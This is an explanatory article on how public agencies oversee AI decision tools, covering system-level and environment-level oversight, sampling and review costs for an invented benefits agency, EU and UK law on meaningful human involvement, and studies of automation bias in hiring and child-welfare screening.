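# Human oversight of AI in public administration, at the level of the system and of its operating environment

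## What are the two levels at which people oversee an AI system?

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing range of office work. The Australian Taxation Office's *ATO AI transparency statement* lists models that look for signs of non-compliance, score accounts for the risk of identity theft and write first drafts of letters. Human oversight is the work people do to keep such systems under control. Caseworkers do it when they reject a recommendation they think is wrong, and officials do it earlier, when they decide whether to let a computer make recommendations about such cases.

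People oversee an AI system at the level of the system itself and at the level of its operating environment. System-level oversight means people checking, correcting, overriding or stopping the system's outputs, whether case by case, by sample or by monitoring. An output is anything the system produces, such as a score, flag, recommendation, text or decision, and overriding it means replacing it with a different one. Environment-level oversight means people deciding and reviewing the conditions under which the agency uses the system. They choose the use case, which is one specific task with its purpose, its users and the people it affects. They also rate its risk, approve it, set monitoring duties and withdraw the system when necessary. The operating environment is everything around the system that shapes its effects: the task, the legal authority for it, the data, the users and their training,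 the workload, the limits on use, the monitoring and the routes of appeal.

Much government automation involves no AI in the usual sense. According to the *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27* (2025) of Services Australia, which pays the country's welfare benefits, the agency had over 600 automated processes in October 2024, and about 95% of its automations follow fixed rules. The tax office does not count if-then rules as AI, because they do not infer from data how to produce an output. Both levels of oversight apply to rule-based automation too, but an official can usually find a fault in a written rule by reading it, which is much harder to do with a model that has learned its behaviour from past cases.

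### An invented benefits agency

Suppose a fictional benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Its technical staff have trained a machine-learning model on past decisions to recommend whether to grant or refuse each claim. A caseworker then decides. Real agencies may be more cautious. Services Australia states in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, last updated in October 2025, that it does not use AI to process claims.

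Four things could go wrong in the invented agency, and the caseworker can put only one of them fully right.

| What is wrong | What a caseworker can do | What only the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads one payslip and recommends a refusal | Override the recommendation and grant the claim | Nothing more is necessary |
| The law requires an official to weigh hardship, and the model ignores it | Weigh hardship in her own cases | Take these claims away from the model, or seek a change in the law |
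| A wage file from employers overstates some people's income | Correct the claims where she notices it | Repair the file and reopen earlier refusals |
| There are too few caseworkers to read the claims | Read less of each claim | Hire staff, or give the model a narrower task |

The bad wage file shows why an overseer's position matters as much as skill. Suppose the file overstates income in 2% of claims, or 2,000 a year, and the agency has 20 caseworkers. Each decides 5,000 claims a year and meets about 100 of the faulty ones, roughly two a week, so each error looks like an isolated slip. A careful caseworker may correct all 100 without knowing that her colleagues are correcting the same fault. Someone has to count the overrides across the whole office, work out what they have in common, and have the authority to get the file repaired.

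Over 220 working days, 100,000 claims come to about 455 a day. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, twenty caseworkers would have about 20 minutes for each claim, and five caseworkers would have about five. A caseworker with five minutes to review a claim and its medical file cannot do it properly, however conscientious she is, and she has no power to give herself more time.

### From proposal to withdrawal

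A use case passes through six stages: proposal, rating, approval, daily operation, review and withdrawal. Agencies name and divide the stages differently, but the order is much the same.

At the proposal stage, somebody suggests a task for the system. Services Australia assesses ideas on the benefit to customers, staff and government, the effort required, the agency's readiness, and the risks of going ahead or not. In *Map*, part of a playbook for managing AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also tells organisations to look for alternatives without AI that would give more trustworthy results. The invented agency might find that a better application form would prevent most of the errors it hopes the model will catch.

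Officials then give the use case a risk rating based on how likely and how severe the harm could be. Services Australia sorts its initiatives into high, medium, low or no risk, and reports high-risk uses of AI to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which oversees the government's AI policy. The rating affects every later step because resources for oversight are limited and, as NIST observes, organisations give more of them to the risks they consider more serious.

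Approval is the decision whether to go ahead. NIST allows an organisation to decide against deploying a system because its risks are too hard to map, even if nobody has shown that it is harmful. An approval also sets conditions. The tax office's policy, for example, limits staff to approved tools for approved use cases. Up to this point the system has handled no real claims, so nearly all of the oversight is at the environment level. Testing is the exception, because people who check trial outputs are doing system-level oversight before the system goes live. Services Australia, for instance, undertakes to try out automation and AI in closed offline settings first.

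In daily operation, oversight happens at both levels at the same time. Caseworkers accept or override the system's recommendations, while managers decide how many claims each caseworker gets and how much training she receives, whether or not the managers think of this as AI oversight.

During review, officials examine the system's results in bulk. They compare its performance with what they expected when they approved it, and they look for uses that nobody approved, which NIST calls "off-label". An agency can neglect this stage for a long time without any visible breakdown. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined 14 AI models that the tax office had built and deployed between July 2023 and May 2024 and found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring. The tax office therefore could not have shown whether the models were performing well. At the time of the audit, the office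 was working on a project to monitor its models across the whole organisation by December 2026.

Stopping an AI system and withdrawing it are separate decisions. If the invented agency's model recommends refusing every claim one Monday morning, a supervisor can exercise system-level oversight by switching it off and having caseworkers carry on by hand. Whoever approved the use case decides whether the model ever comes back. Services Australia's strategy provides for stopping by including "off" switches in the design and committing to pause at once any system that no longer meets its requirements. NIST recommends that organisations set in advance the level of risk above which they will not deploy a system or will retire it early. It also recommends that they track effects after retirement. This would matter in the invented agency, where people whom the model helped to refuse would still be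 without their benefit.

Because the strategy and the transparency statement record what Services Australia intends to do, they are good evidence of how an agency plans the stages but weak evidence of how it carries them out when it is busy.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", which recur in writing about human oversight, both describe oversight at the level of the system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene.

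The tax office keeps a human in the loop when it looks for identity theft. A model scores every account on myID, a digital identity service, for the likelihood of theft, and investigators review the ranked results and decide whether to suspend an account. The office uses other models to prompt people filling in an online tax return when an amount differs from what similar taxpayers enter. These prompts appear in real time, so no official could approve each one. Staff are on the loop at best, because they can only watch how the prompts perform and change or stop them.

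In practice, "human in the loop" is used more loosely. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), part of the state's policy on responsible AI use, allows that checking a sample may be enough human review for repetitive work such as AI-assisted reading of scanned text. Sampling is a good form of system-level oversight, but nobody approves the pages outside the sample, so on the strict definition those pages have no human in the loop. Readers who see the phrase in an agency's policy should find out which meaning the agency intends.

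The third phrase, human in command, refers to people making the broader decisions about what the system is for, when the agency uses it and whether it uses it at all. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites European Union guidelines from 2019 for all three phrases and describes command as accountability at the level of governance, where people keep ultimate authority over the system's objectives. In an agency, people exercise that authority by choosing, approving and withdrawing the task, so command belongs mostly to the environment level.

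The ultimate authority of a person in command also includes the power to reject a single result. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate command with a researcher who reads a model's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial and then approves, changes or rejects them. This role is very hard to distinguish from that of a human in the loop. A public agency can more usefully tell the two apart by asking what the person can change. The caseworker can change the decision on the claim in front of her, but only somebody in command can change how the model handles next year's 100,000 claims.

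The choice between in the loop and on the loop is an environment-level decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić would put a human in the loop where the risk is high or medium and on the loop where it is low. They developed this proposal using examples from finance, education and healthcare, so a public agency would still have to test it. Once the agency has chosen an arrangement, someone also has to make it work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because organisations implement the arrangement badly or because the human lacks control over the system. A caseworker can fix neither problem while handling cases. The EDPS also points out that people can exercise judgement during design and in audits after the decision, as well as in live monitoring.

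Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, go further and call all three arrangements "partial expressions of oversight". They argue that people also oversee AI when they shape the conditions under which systems develop. The paper is theoretical, and its remedy is to educate the whole population, which is very different from managing a benefits office. But its point also applies to an agency, because describing a person's position in relation to one output leaves out most of what determines the quality of that output.

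### Other names for the same division

Several public bodies distinguish roughly between a "system level" and an "operating environment", but they use other names for them. There is no settled official doctrine that pairs the two.

After auditing the tax office, the ANAO advised all Australian government bodies to define roles and responsibilities "at both the enterprise level and the AI system level". The enterprise level covers matters such as strategy, organisation-wide risk and a central inventory of AI systems. The ANAO's system level is wider than system-level oversight as defined here, because it includes responsibility for a model as a whole, including its design and evaluation, as well as checks on its output.

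ANU Cybernetics reproduces a transparency statement of February 2026 in which an Australian government agency distinguishes "executive oversight" from "human oversight", although people do both. Executive oversight means keeping the agency's adoption of AI within the level of risk it accepts, and human oversight means that authorised staff monitor outputs. Services Australia does not make this distinction and lists offline trials, evaluation before use and the pausing of systems as safeguards alongside a human "in the loop" who checks outputs.

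The other level is the operating environment. NIST includes the "operational environment", along with social norms and the people affected, in the context of use that an organisation should define before it deploys a system. The law firm DLA Piper comes closest to the wording used here. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and the firm reads this as directing attention to the user organisation's "operating environment" as well as to the supplier's design choices. Although this is a law firm's interpretation of the Act, it supports the idea that an organisation cannot buy adequate oversight along with the software.

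### Business experts

A business expert is an official who knows the programme, its law and its clients, as distinct from the technical staff who build or run the system. "Business" here means the agency's own line of work. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* lists a similar category, "business domain experts", separately from security staff, lawyers and end users. In a benefits office, business experts and end users overlap, because an experienced caseworker both uses the model and is an expert on the programme.

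Business experts appear at both levels because the same knowledge is useful at each. In the invented agency, for example, a claimant's bank statement shows one large deposit, which the model treats as income, so it recommends refusal. The caseworker recognises the deposit as a back payment of another benefit, which the law in this example requires her to ignore, and she grants the claim. Before the model was approved, an expert with the same knowledge could have asked how it would treat back payments. Technical staff might not think to ask. They can measure how often the model agrees with past decisions, but that figure doesn't show whether those decisions were lawful.

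Some official guidance allows agencies to involve people who know the programme, and some recommends it. The DTA (2025) allows an AI impact assessment to be completed by a policy or project officer from the business area that will use the system, or by a technical, data, governance or risk specialist. An agency could therefore assign the task to somebody who has never worked on the programme. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommends that agencies consult the offices responsible for law, policy, finances, staffing and technology throughout a system's lifespan. This would bring programme knowledge into the review and withdrawal of a system as well as its approval. NIST calls for teams with broad expertise in the subject and enough independence to ask critical questions.

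Independence may be the hardest of these to arrange. A caseworker who suspects that the wage file is wrong has to find time between claims to tell a manager who may have championed the model. The invented agency could partly address this by releasing a few experienced caseworkers for half a day each week to review the overrides with the technical staff, and by letting them report their findings directly to the official who can suspend the use case.

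## How do officials check and correct an AI system's outputs?

Officials can approve every output before it takes effect, review only the exceptions, read a random sample, monitor the totals, override a single output or stop the system. These methods catch different errors and require very different amounts of resources, so an agency usually needs several of them.

To compare the costs, suppose the invented benefits agency's model makes the wrong recommendation in 2% of the 100,000 claims, or 2,000 a year. A caseworker takes 20 minutes to read a claim and notices 60% of the wrong recommendations she reviews. Real reviewers do better or worse than this assumed 60%, depending on the task.

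| What caseworkers read | Hours of reading | Errors corrected | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 33,300 | 1,200 | 28 |
| Every claim, twice, by two people working independently | 66,700 | 1,680 | 40 |
| The 10% of claims where the model is least confident | 3,300 | 600 | 6 |
| A random 5% of claims | 1,700 | 60 | 28 |

The figures for the least confident 10% also assume that half of all the errors fall in that group.

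### Approving every output

Caseworkers who must approve every recommendation have a chance to catch any error, even a single misread payslip, before it affects anyone. They still miss 800 of the 2,000 errors, and those wrong decisions go out with an official's approval.

Each correction takes 28 hours of reading, nearly four working days, because 49 out of every 50 recommendations are right. An agency that bought the model to save time will be tempted to shorten the reading. At five minutes a claim, each correction would take seven hours if caseworkers still noticed 60% of the errors, which is unlikely.

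A second reader catches more errors. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes two forms of this "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel form, each person decides without knowing the other's decision. If two caseworkers each miss 40% of errors independently, both miss only 16%, so the agency corrects another 480 errors. Each additional correction takes 69 hours. Real caseworkers are less independent than this, since both may trust the same faulty wage file.

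It therefore makes sense to reserve the second reader for decisions with severe consequences. The EU's AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and migration.

### Reviewing the exceptions

The agency could instead let most recommendations take effect automatically and send caseworkers only the doubtful ones. In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in use and called this arrangement "conditionally autonomous". In their hypothetical example, a social media platform's AI system scores its confidence that a post breaks the rules and removes the post if the score is above a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, a moderator decides, and a second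 moderator must agree before the post is removed.

Reviewing exceptions takes only six hours per correction because caseworkers spend their time where errors are common. But it misses the other 1,000 errors, which are among 90,000 claims that nobody reads. A model can assign high confidence to a wrong output. For example, when the wage file overstates somebody's income, the figure looks ordinary and doesn't lower the model's confidence.

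The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot detect their own limits, and that those that do detect uncertainty may have no mechanism for handing the case to a person. It suggests that a welfare system should refer any claim to an official if the declared income conflicts with income records. Officials can write that rule without relying on the model's confidence.

Officials can also choose which outputs to review based on how serious the consequences are. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* from the UK Government (2025) tells departments to ensure that people validate any high-risk decision influenced by AI. Following that principle, the benefits agency might have caseworkers read every refusal but let grants through without review. The agency would then discover a wrong grant only after overpaying the claimant, and would ask for the money back.

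### Reading a random sample

Reviewing a 5% random sample corrects only about 60 errors. Each error takes as much work to find and correct as it would under full review, because a randomly chosen claim is no more likely to be wrong than any other. The agency samples mainly to learn about the 95,000 claims outside the sample.

Caseworkers would find about 60 errors in the 5,000 sampled claims, or 1.2%. Because they notice only 60% of errors, the agency should divide this rate by 0.6, which gives the true rate of 2%. Allowing for sampling error, it could be 95% confident that the rate was between about 1.5% and 2.5%. Without the correction, the agency would report 1,200 errors a year instead of 2,000.

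To make this correction, the agency has to know how many errors its reviewers miss. It can estimate this by having two people read the same sample independently. Suppose each finds 60 errors, and 36 errors are on both lists. The second reader found 36 of the first reader's 60, so she notices about 60% of errors. Since she found 60 in all, the sample contains about 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 errors. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, the true total is higher.

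Another way is to plant errors. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, a technique that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener which ones she caught. A benefits agency could similarly add test claims containing known errors to the ordinary work.

Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose a fault affects 0.1% of cases, or 100 people a year. A random sample of 1,000 claims has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one of them. Because caseworkers miss some errors, each sampled claim has only a 0.06% chance of revealing the fault, and the chance of noticing it in the sample falls to about 45% (1 − 0.9994^1000). The agency would have to read about 5,000 claims to raise that to 95%. Even then, caseworkers would notice only about three affected claims and might not see what they had in common.

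A business expert can shorten the search by suggesting where to look. If all 100 affected people are among 2,000 self-employed claimants, the fault affects 5% of that group. Reading 100 randomly chosen claims from the group gives the same 95% chance of noticing the fault as reading 5,000 from the whole population. The agency still needs a general sample, because experts can only direct a search towards faults they suspect.

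The EDPS points out that sampling also comes late, since reviewers usually read sampled decisions after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may have no immediate way to get an error corrected. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An agency that does this must weight the results when it estimates the overall error rate, or the larger share of difficult cases will make the system look less accurate than it is.

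### Monitoring the totals

Officials can check the model without reading individual claims by tracking how many it recommends refusing, how often caseworkers disagree with it, and how many refusals claimants successfully appeal. A sudden change in any of these figures may reveal a widespread fault.

Suppose the invented agency normally refuses 25% of the roughly 2,270 claims it handles each week. It would expect about 568 refusals a week, with most weeks falling between 527 and 609 by chance. If a fault in the wage file caused another 2% of claims to be refused, the weekly figure would rise to about 614, and an analyst should notice within a week or two. A fault affecting 0.1% of claims would add only two refusals a week, too few to distinguish from chance even over a whole year.

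Monitoring takes few resources once the agency has the data, but it cannot identify which refusals are wrong. It also detects changes better than constant faults. If the wage file was already faulty when the agency first measured refusals, a refusal rate of 27% would look normal.

The UK Government acknowledges that nobody can review a chatbot's answers in real time, and tells departments to rely on testing before launch, regular checks once the tool is live, and user reports that prompt a human review. Users will report some errors less reliably than others, because a person who receives a plausible but wrong answer may never realise it is wrong.

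### Overriding an output and stopping the system

An override quickly corrects an error that a person has found in one case, but caseworkers can also override correct recommendations. If they correct 1,200 wrong recommendations but also reject 1% of the 98,000 correct ones, they introduce 980 new errors, for a net reduction of only 220. If they rejected more than about 1.2% of the correct recommendations, the agency would make fewer errors by following the model every time. An agency should therefore check a sample of overrides as well as a sample of approvals.

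Some systems don't let officials override their outputs, including an Australian rule-based tool that classifies older people's need for care. Where officials can override an output, doing so normally doesn't change the model. Caseworkers should therefore record why they overrode it, so that whoever can fix the model knows the reason.

Stopping the system prevents more errors of the same kind, though it doesn't correct past decisions. The wage file causes about nine wrong recommendations each working day, so waiting two weeks means about 90 more. But stopping also delays claims. If caseworkers need 40 minutes for a claim without the model, the 20 of them can decide only 225 of the day's 455 claims, and after two weeks about 2,300 people are waiting for an answer. A supervisor would have a much better choice if they could switch the model off only for claims that rely on the wage file, but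 someone has to build that partial switch before the emergency.

### When the law treats a review as human involvement

A caseworker who approves an AI system's outputs without reading them has not reviewed them. Under European law, whether a person has reviewed a decision depends on what they contributed to it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law that protects the person's interests. An agency might try to avoid the article by having a caseworker sign each decision.

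The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the customer "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, nobody would owe the person an explanation, because the lender would not have one and SCHUFA would have no duty to give one.

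The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it does not settle how much a caseworker may rely on a model inside her own agency. By the same reasoning, however, a caseworker's purely formal signature is a poor defence.

The UK has since rewritten its own version of Article 22. Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Data protection and privacy*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. According to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

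The UK no longer generally forbids solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation that makes significant decisions this way must tell people about them, let them make representations, give them access to human intervention and let them contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when it uses health records or other sensitive data. If the invented agency let 90,000 recommendations take effect unread, it would have to provide these safeguards to everyone affected.

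The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. On that wording, a decision would not count as entirely automated if an official could have intervened but never looked at it. For other public bodies, the minister may issue regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement.

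Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their outputs, disregard or override them, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists by purpose, including decisions on eligibility for public benefits, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 14 sets no minimum reading time or maximum caseload, so the agency still has to decide both.

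### What a reviewer needs

The critical question in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can really influence the decision before it applies, and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to change it. Discretion is the legal freedom to weigh the circumstances of a case instead of applying a fixed rule. The ICO published its more general draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March 2026 and intends to develop a statutory code from it. Organisations seem to need the guidance, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that they apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

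Competence includes knowing how the system fails. The EDPS, which says it is not offering a legal interpretation, recommends showing reviewers examples of wrong recommendations during training, because research has found that seeing failures can reduce automation bias. A caseworker who has seen the model wrongly classify a back payment as income knows to check for that error in other cases.

The caseworker also needs information from outside the system. If her screen shows only the model's summary of a bank statement, she can check whether the recommendation follows from the summary but not whether the summary is right. An explanation of the model's reasoning won't help with that, and the EDPS warns that a simple, convincing explanation may make people rely more on a wrong recommendation. One remedy is to ask the caseworker for her own decision before she sees the model's. This gives the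 agency two independent assessments, but it loses most of the time the model was supposed to save.

The time an official needs to check an output depends on the question. Comparing a payslip with the figure the model extracted from it takes seconds, but deciding whether losing a benefit would cause hardship takes much longer. If an agency sets the same time target for both, its officials will check payslips well but judge hardship poorly.

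Finally, the reviewer must be free to disagree with the system. The ICO has long held this view. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), it wanted reviewers to have authority to override the system and confidence that nobody would penalise them for doing so. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers at public job centres in Poland used a profiling tool that sorted unemployed people into three groups for different levels of support. The tool scored people by fixed rules, without machine learning. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

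Written records can make some of these conditions visible. Oregon's documentation rule of June 2026 requires agencies to state what people must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. The reviewer should be able to say honestly that she takes responsibility for the output, including blame if it is wrong. For a low-risk internal task, she may scan the output and check the facts that would cause harm if wrong. Higher-risk uses need more detailed review requirements and specific safeguards.

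Oregon requires a review log only where an agency thinks it appropriate, and often accepts an existing step such as signing a document or closing a ticket. That saves paperwork on minor tasks. But a signature does not show what the reviewer checked, and an agency that keeps no record of rejected outputs cannot calculate how often its staff disagree with the system.

Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, ADGM, advises organisations to track how often and why reviewers accept or reject outputs, and to flag routine agreement. Acceptance rates are useful but easy to misread. In the invented agency, a perfect caseworker would accept 98% of recommendations, a typical one 98.8% and one who read nothing 100%. A typical caseworker handles about 417 claims a month and would override about five recommendations. The chance of her overriding none is less than 1%, so a month without overrides is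 a good reason to look at her work. The difference between 98% and 98.8% is too small to detect in a month, and planted errors would reveal it sooner.

### Accepting and rejecting in the Home Office's tool

The screen and the steps behind it can also make a reviewer more likely to agree with the system. In immigration enforcement, the UK Home Office uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a rule-based tool that does not use machine learning. According to the department's own account in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), staff write rules that include or exclude records with certain features, and the tool produces a prioritised list of cases with the action to consider next. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

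Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained internal documents after a year of freedom of information requests. Its report *Automating the hostile environment* says that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. A tired official with a backlog can therefore save work by accepting.

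An agency has good reason to ask for explanations of rejections, since it can use them to find faults in its rules. But when only rejections need an explanation, rejecting takes more work than accepting. The Home Office could require a short reason for acceptances too, or for a random sample of them if explaining every one would take too long.

The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that it encourages staff to reject any they consider inappropriate. After a recommendation is accepted, an official must still enter it in the main casework system before the action starts. The department also said that IPIC helps decide which case a caseworker should deal with next, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International disputes that its role is this limited, pointing to training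 materials that mention bail conditions and removals from the country.

The extra step in the casework system is a safeguard only if the official thinks again when she reaches it. Officials with no target for acceptances may still have one for the number of cases they complete, and Privacy International fears that the pressure of caseloads will lead to rubber-stamping.

The ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation in a freedom of information dispute and ruled that the department could withhold parts of the documents. It did not decide whether the officials' review was meaningful under data protection law.

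Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), made to the ICO on 18 August, concerns IPIC and a second tool, which makes recommendations on the electronic tagging of migrants. It alleges that unclear guidance and "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, so that some decisions may in effect be solely automated. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the regulator is looking into the claims. The complaint relies on the old Article 22, but the ICO maintains that this version also required human involvement to be more than token.

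The Home Office says it checks IPIC's data and rules once a year on a random sample. This can find a bad rule, but a rule that went wrong just after one check could operate for nearly a year before the next. To test the officials' review as well, the department could give experienced caseworkers a sample of accepted cases without IPIC's recommendation and compare their decisions with the originals.

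## How well do people catch the system's mistakes?

The 60% catch rate at the invented benefits agency is an assumption, and research has not established a rate for officials in general. In one American county, child welfare workers were often not misled by scores that a technical fault had distorted. In a large European experiment, professionals rejected almost half of an AI system's advice but still discriminated in the same direction as the system. Reviewers' ability to catch mistakes seems to depend largely on what they can see besides the output and whether they were already inclined to agree with it.

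### Trusting the system too much, too little or selectively

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calls omission and commission. A caseworker makes an omission error when she fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and a commission error when she acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. In the benefits agency, she might grant a fraudulent claim that the model passed, or refuse a valid one because the model recommended refusal.

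The opposite failing is algorithm aversion. People who have seen a system make a mistake may start to ignore it, even when it is more accurate than they are. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a right answer to find, such as whether a machine has a fault. Researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where everyone is sometimes wrong. Officials do both kinds of work, diagnosing when they read a payslip and forecasting when they judge whether a child will come to harm. De-Arteaga and her co-authors also cite evidence that people rely on a system too much when tasks are complex or time is short, and that they do so less when they have to answer for their decisions.

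Reviewers can also show selective adherence, following advice when it fits what they already believe. In one pair of experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The results showed no automation bias. But participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from a human expert. Trained officials who know that their agency's tool may be biased could behave differently.

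An average catch rate doesn't show whether people miss more of the errors that harm a particular group. Suppose a caseworker suspects that self-employed people conceal income. She may examine every recommendation to pay them but accept every recommendation to refuse them without checking it. She could then catch 60% of errors overall but hardly any of those that harm self-employed claimants.

### Professionals with discriminatory advice

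The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues began the study, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, in February 2023 by having 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of how well they worked. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.

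The researchers then trained machine-learning models to predict who would work well or repay well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The screen showed each applicant's overall grade and how each characteristic had contributed to it. The researchers told people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also paid the professionals more for choosing applicants who had actually performed better.

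In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Choosing between the two applicants by coin toss would have produced 50% agreement. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but those with AI earned no more than those without it.

The advice nevertheless changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they rejected much of the advice but not the biased part, and they discriminated against women and Italians.

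One reason may be that nobody can see discrimination in a single pair of applicants. If the model ranks Applicant A, a man with a good interview, above Applicant B, a woman with a poor one, the choice looks reasonable. The bias shows up only when somebody compares many choices, which is a job for whoever monitors the system.

Before choosing, each professional in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. The models changed the average choice, but these preferences influenced choices about equally with the fair model, the generic model and no AI. The paper concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion and overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, which is a broader claim than its statistics support.

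The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. They also wanted to be told whether their decisions had been right. Reviewers in a busy public office may never get that feedback either. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a part of the Commission that worked on the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

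These results may not apply to a public agency, because the participants worked in private firms or banks, the stakes were a few euros, and nobody had a legal duty to give reasons or hear an appeal. The models may also have looked better than they were, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 applicants and kept none back for a final test. But the study shows that skilled people can pass on a bias even after being warned about it and shown how the model reached its grades.

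### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers take calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model trained on past cases. It scores, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child will be the subject of another call or will be removed from home. If the removal score is 18 or more, a worker who decides not to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

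Some time after the launch, somebody discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so the tool had displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did. They used 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls on which the workers had no choice.

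The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after its launch, but chose different ones. Among referrals with a correct removal score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They were also good at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. For the children at highest risk, even a removal score more than 12 points too low did not visibly change the chance of an investigation.

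The hotline workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the referrals that the tool labelled as needing a supervisor's approval to drop. When the tool had applied that label by mistake, they still investigated 57%. Below the top range of scores, they showed little sign of noticing overestimates. A worker may reasonably fear missing an endangered child more than making an unnecessary visit, though such a visit also burdens the family.

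A second record suggests the workers' suspicions were sound. After an investigation begins, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened cases for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the rest.

The workers had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's own records, where the information that the tool had lost was still correct. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and her co-authors think that all of this probably helped them catch the tool's mistakes, but could not test each factor separately. They also question whether people hired after the launch would do as well. This matters for any agency that plans to keep a tool for ten years, because it will gradually lose the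 staff who have worked without it.

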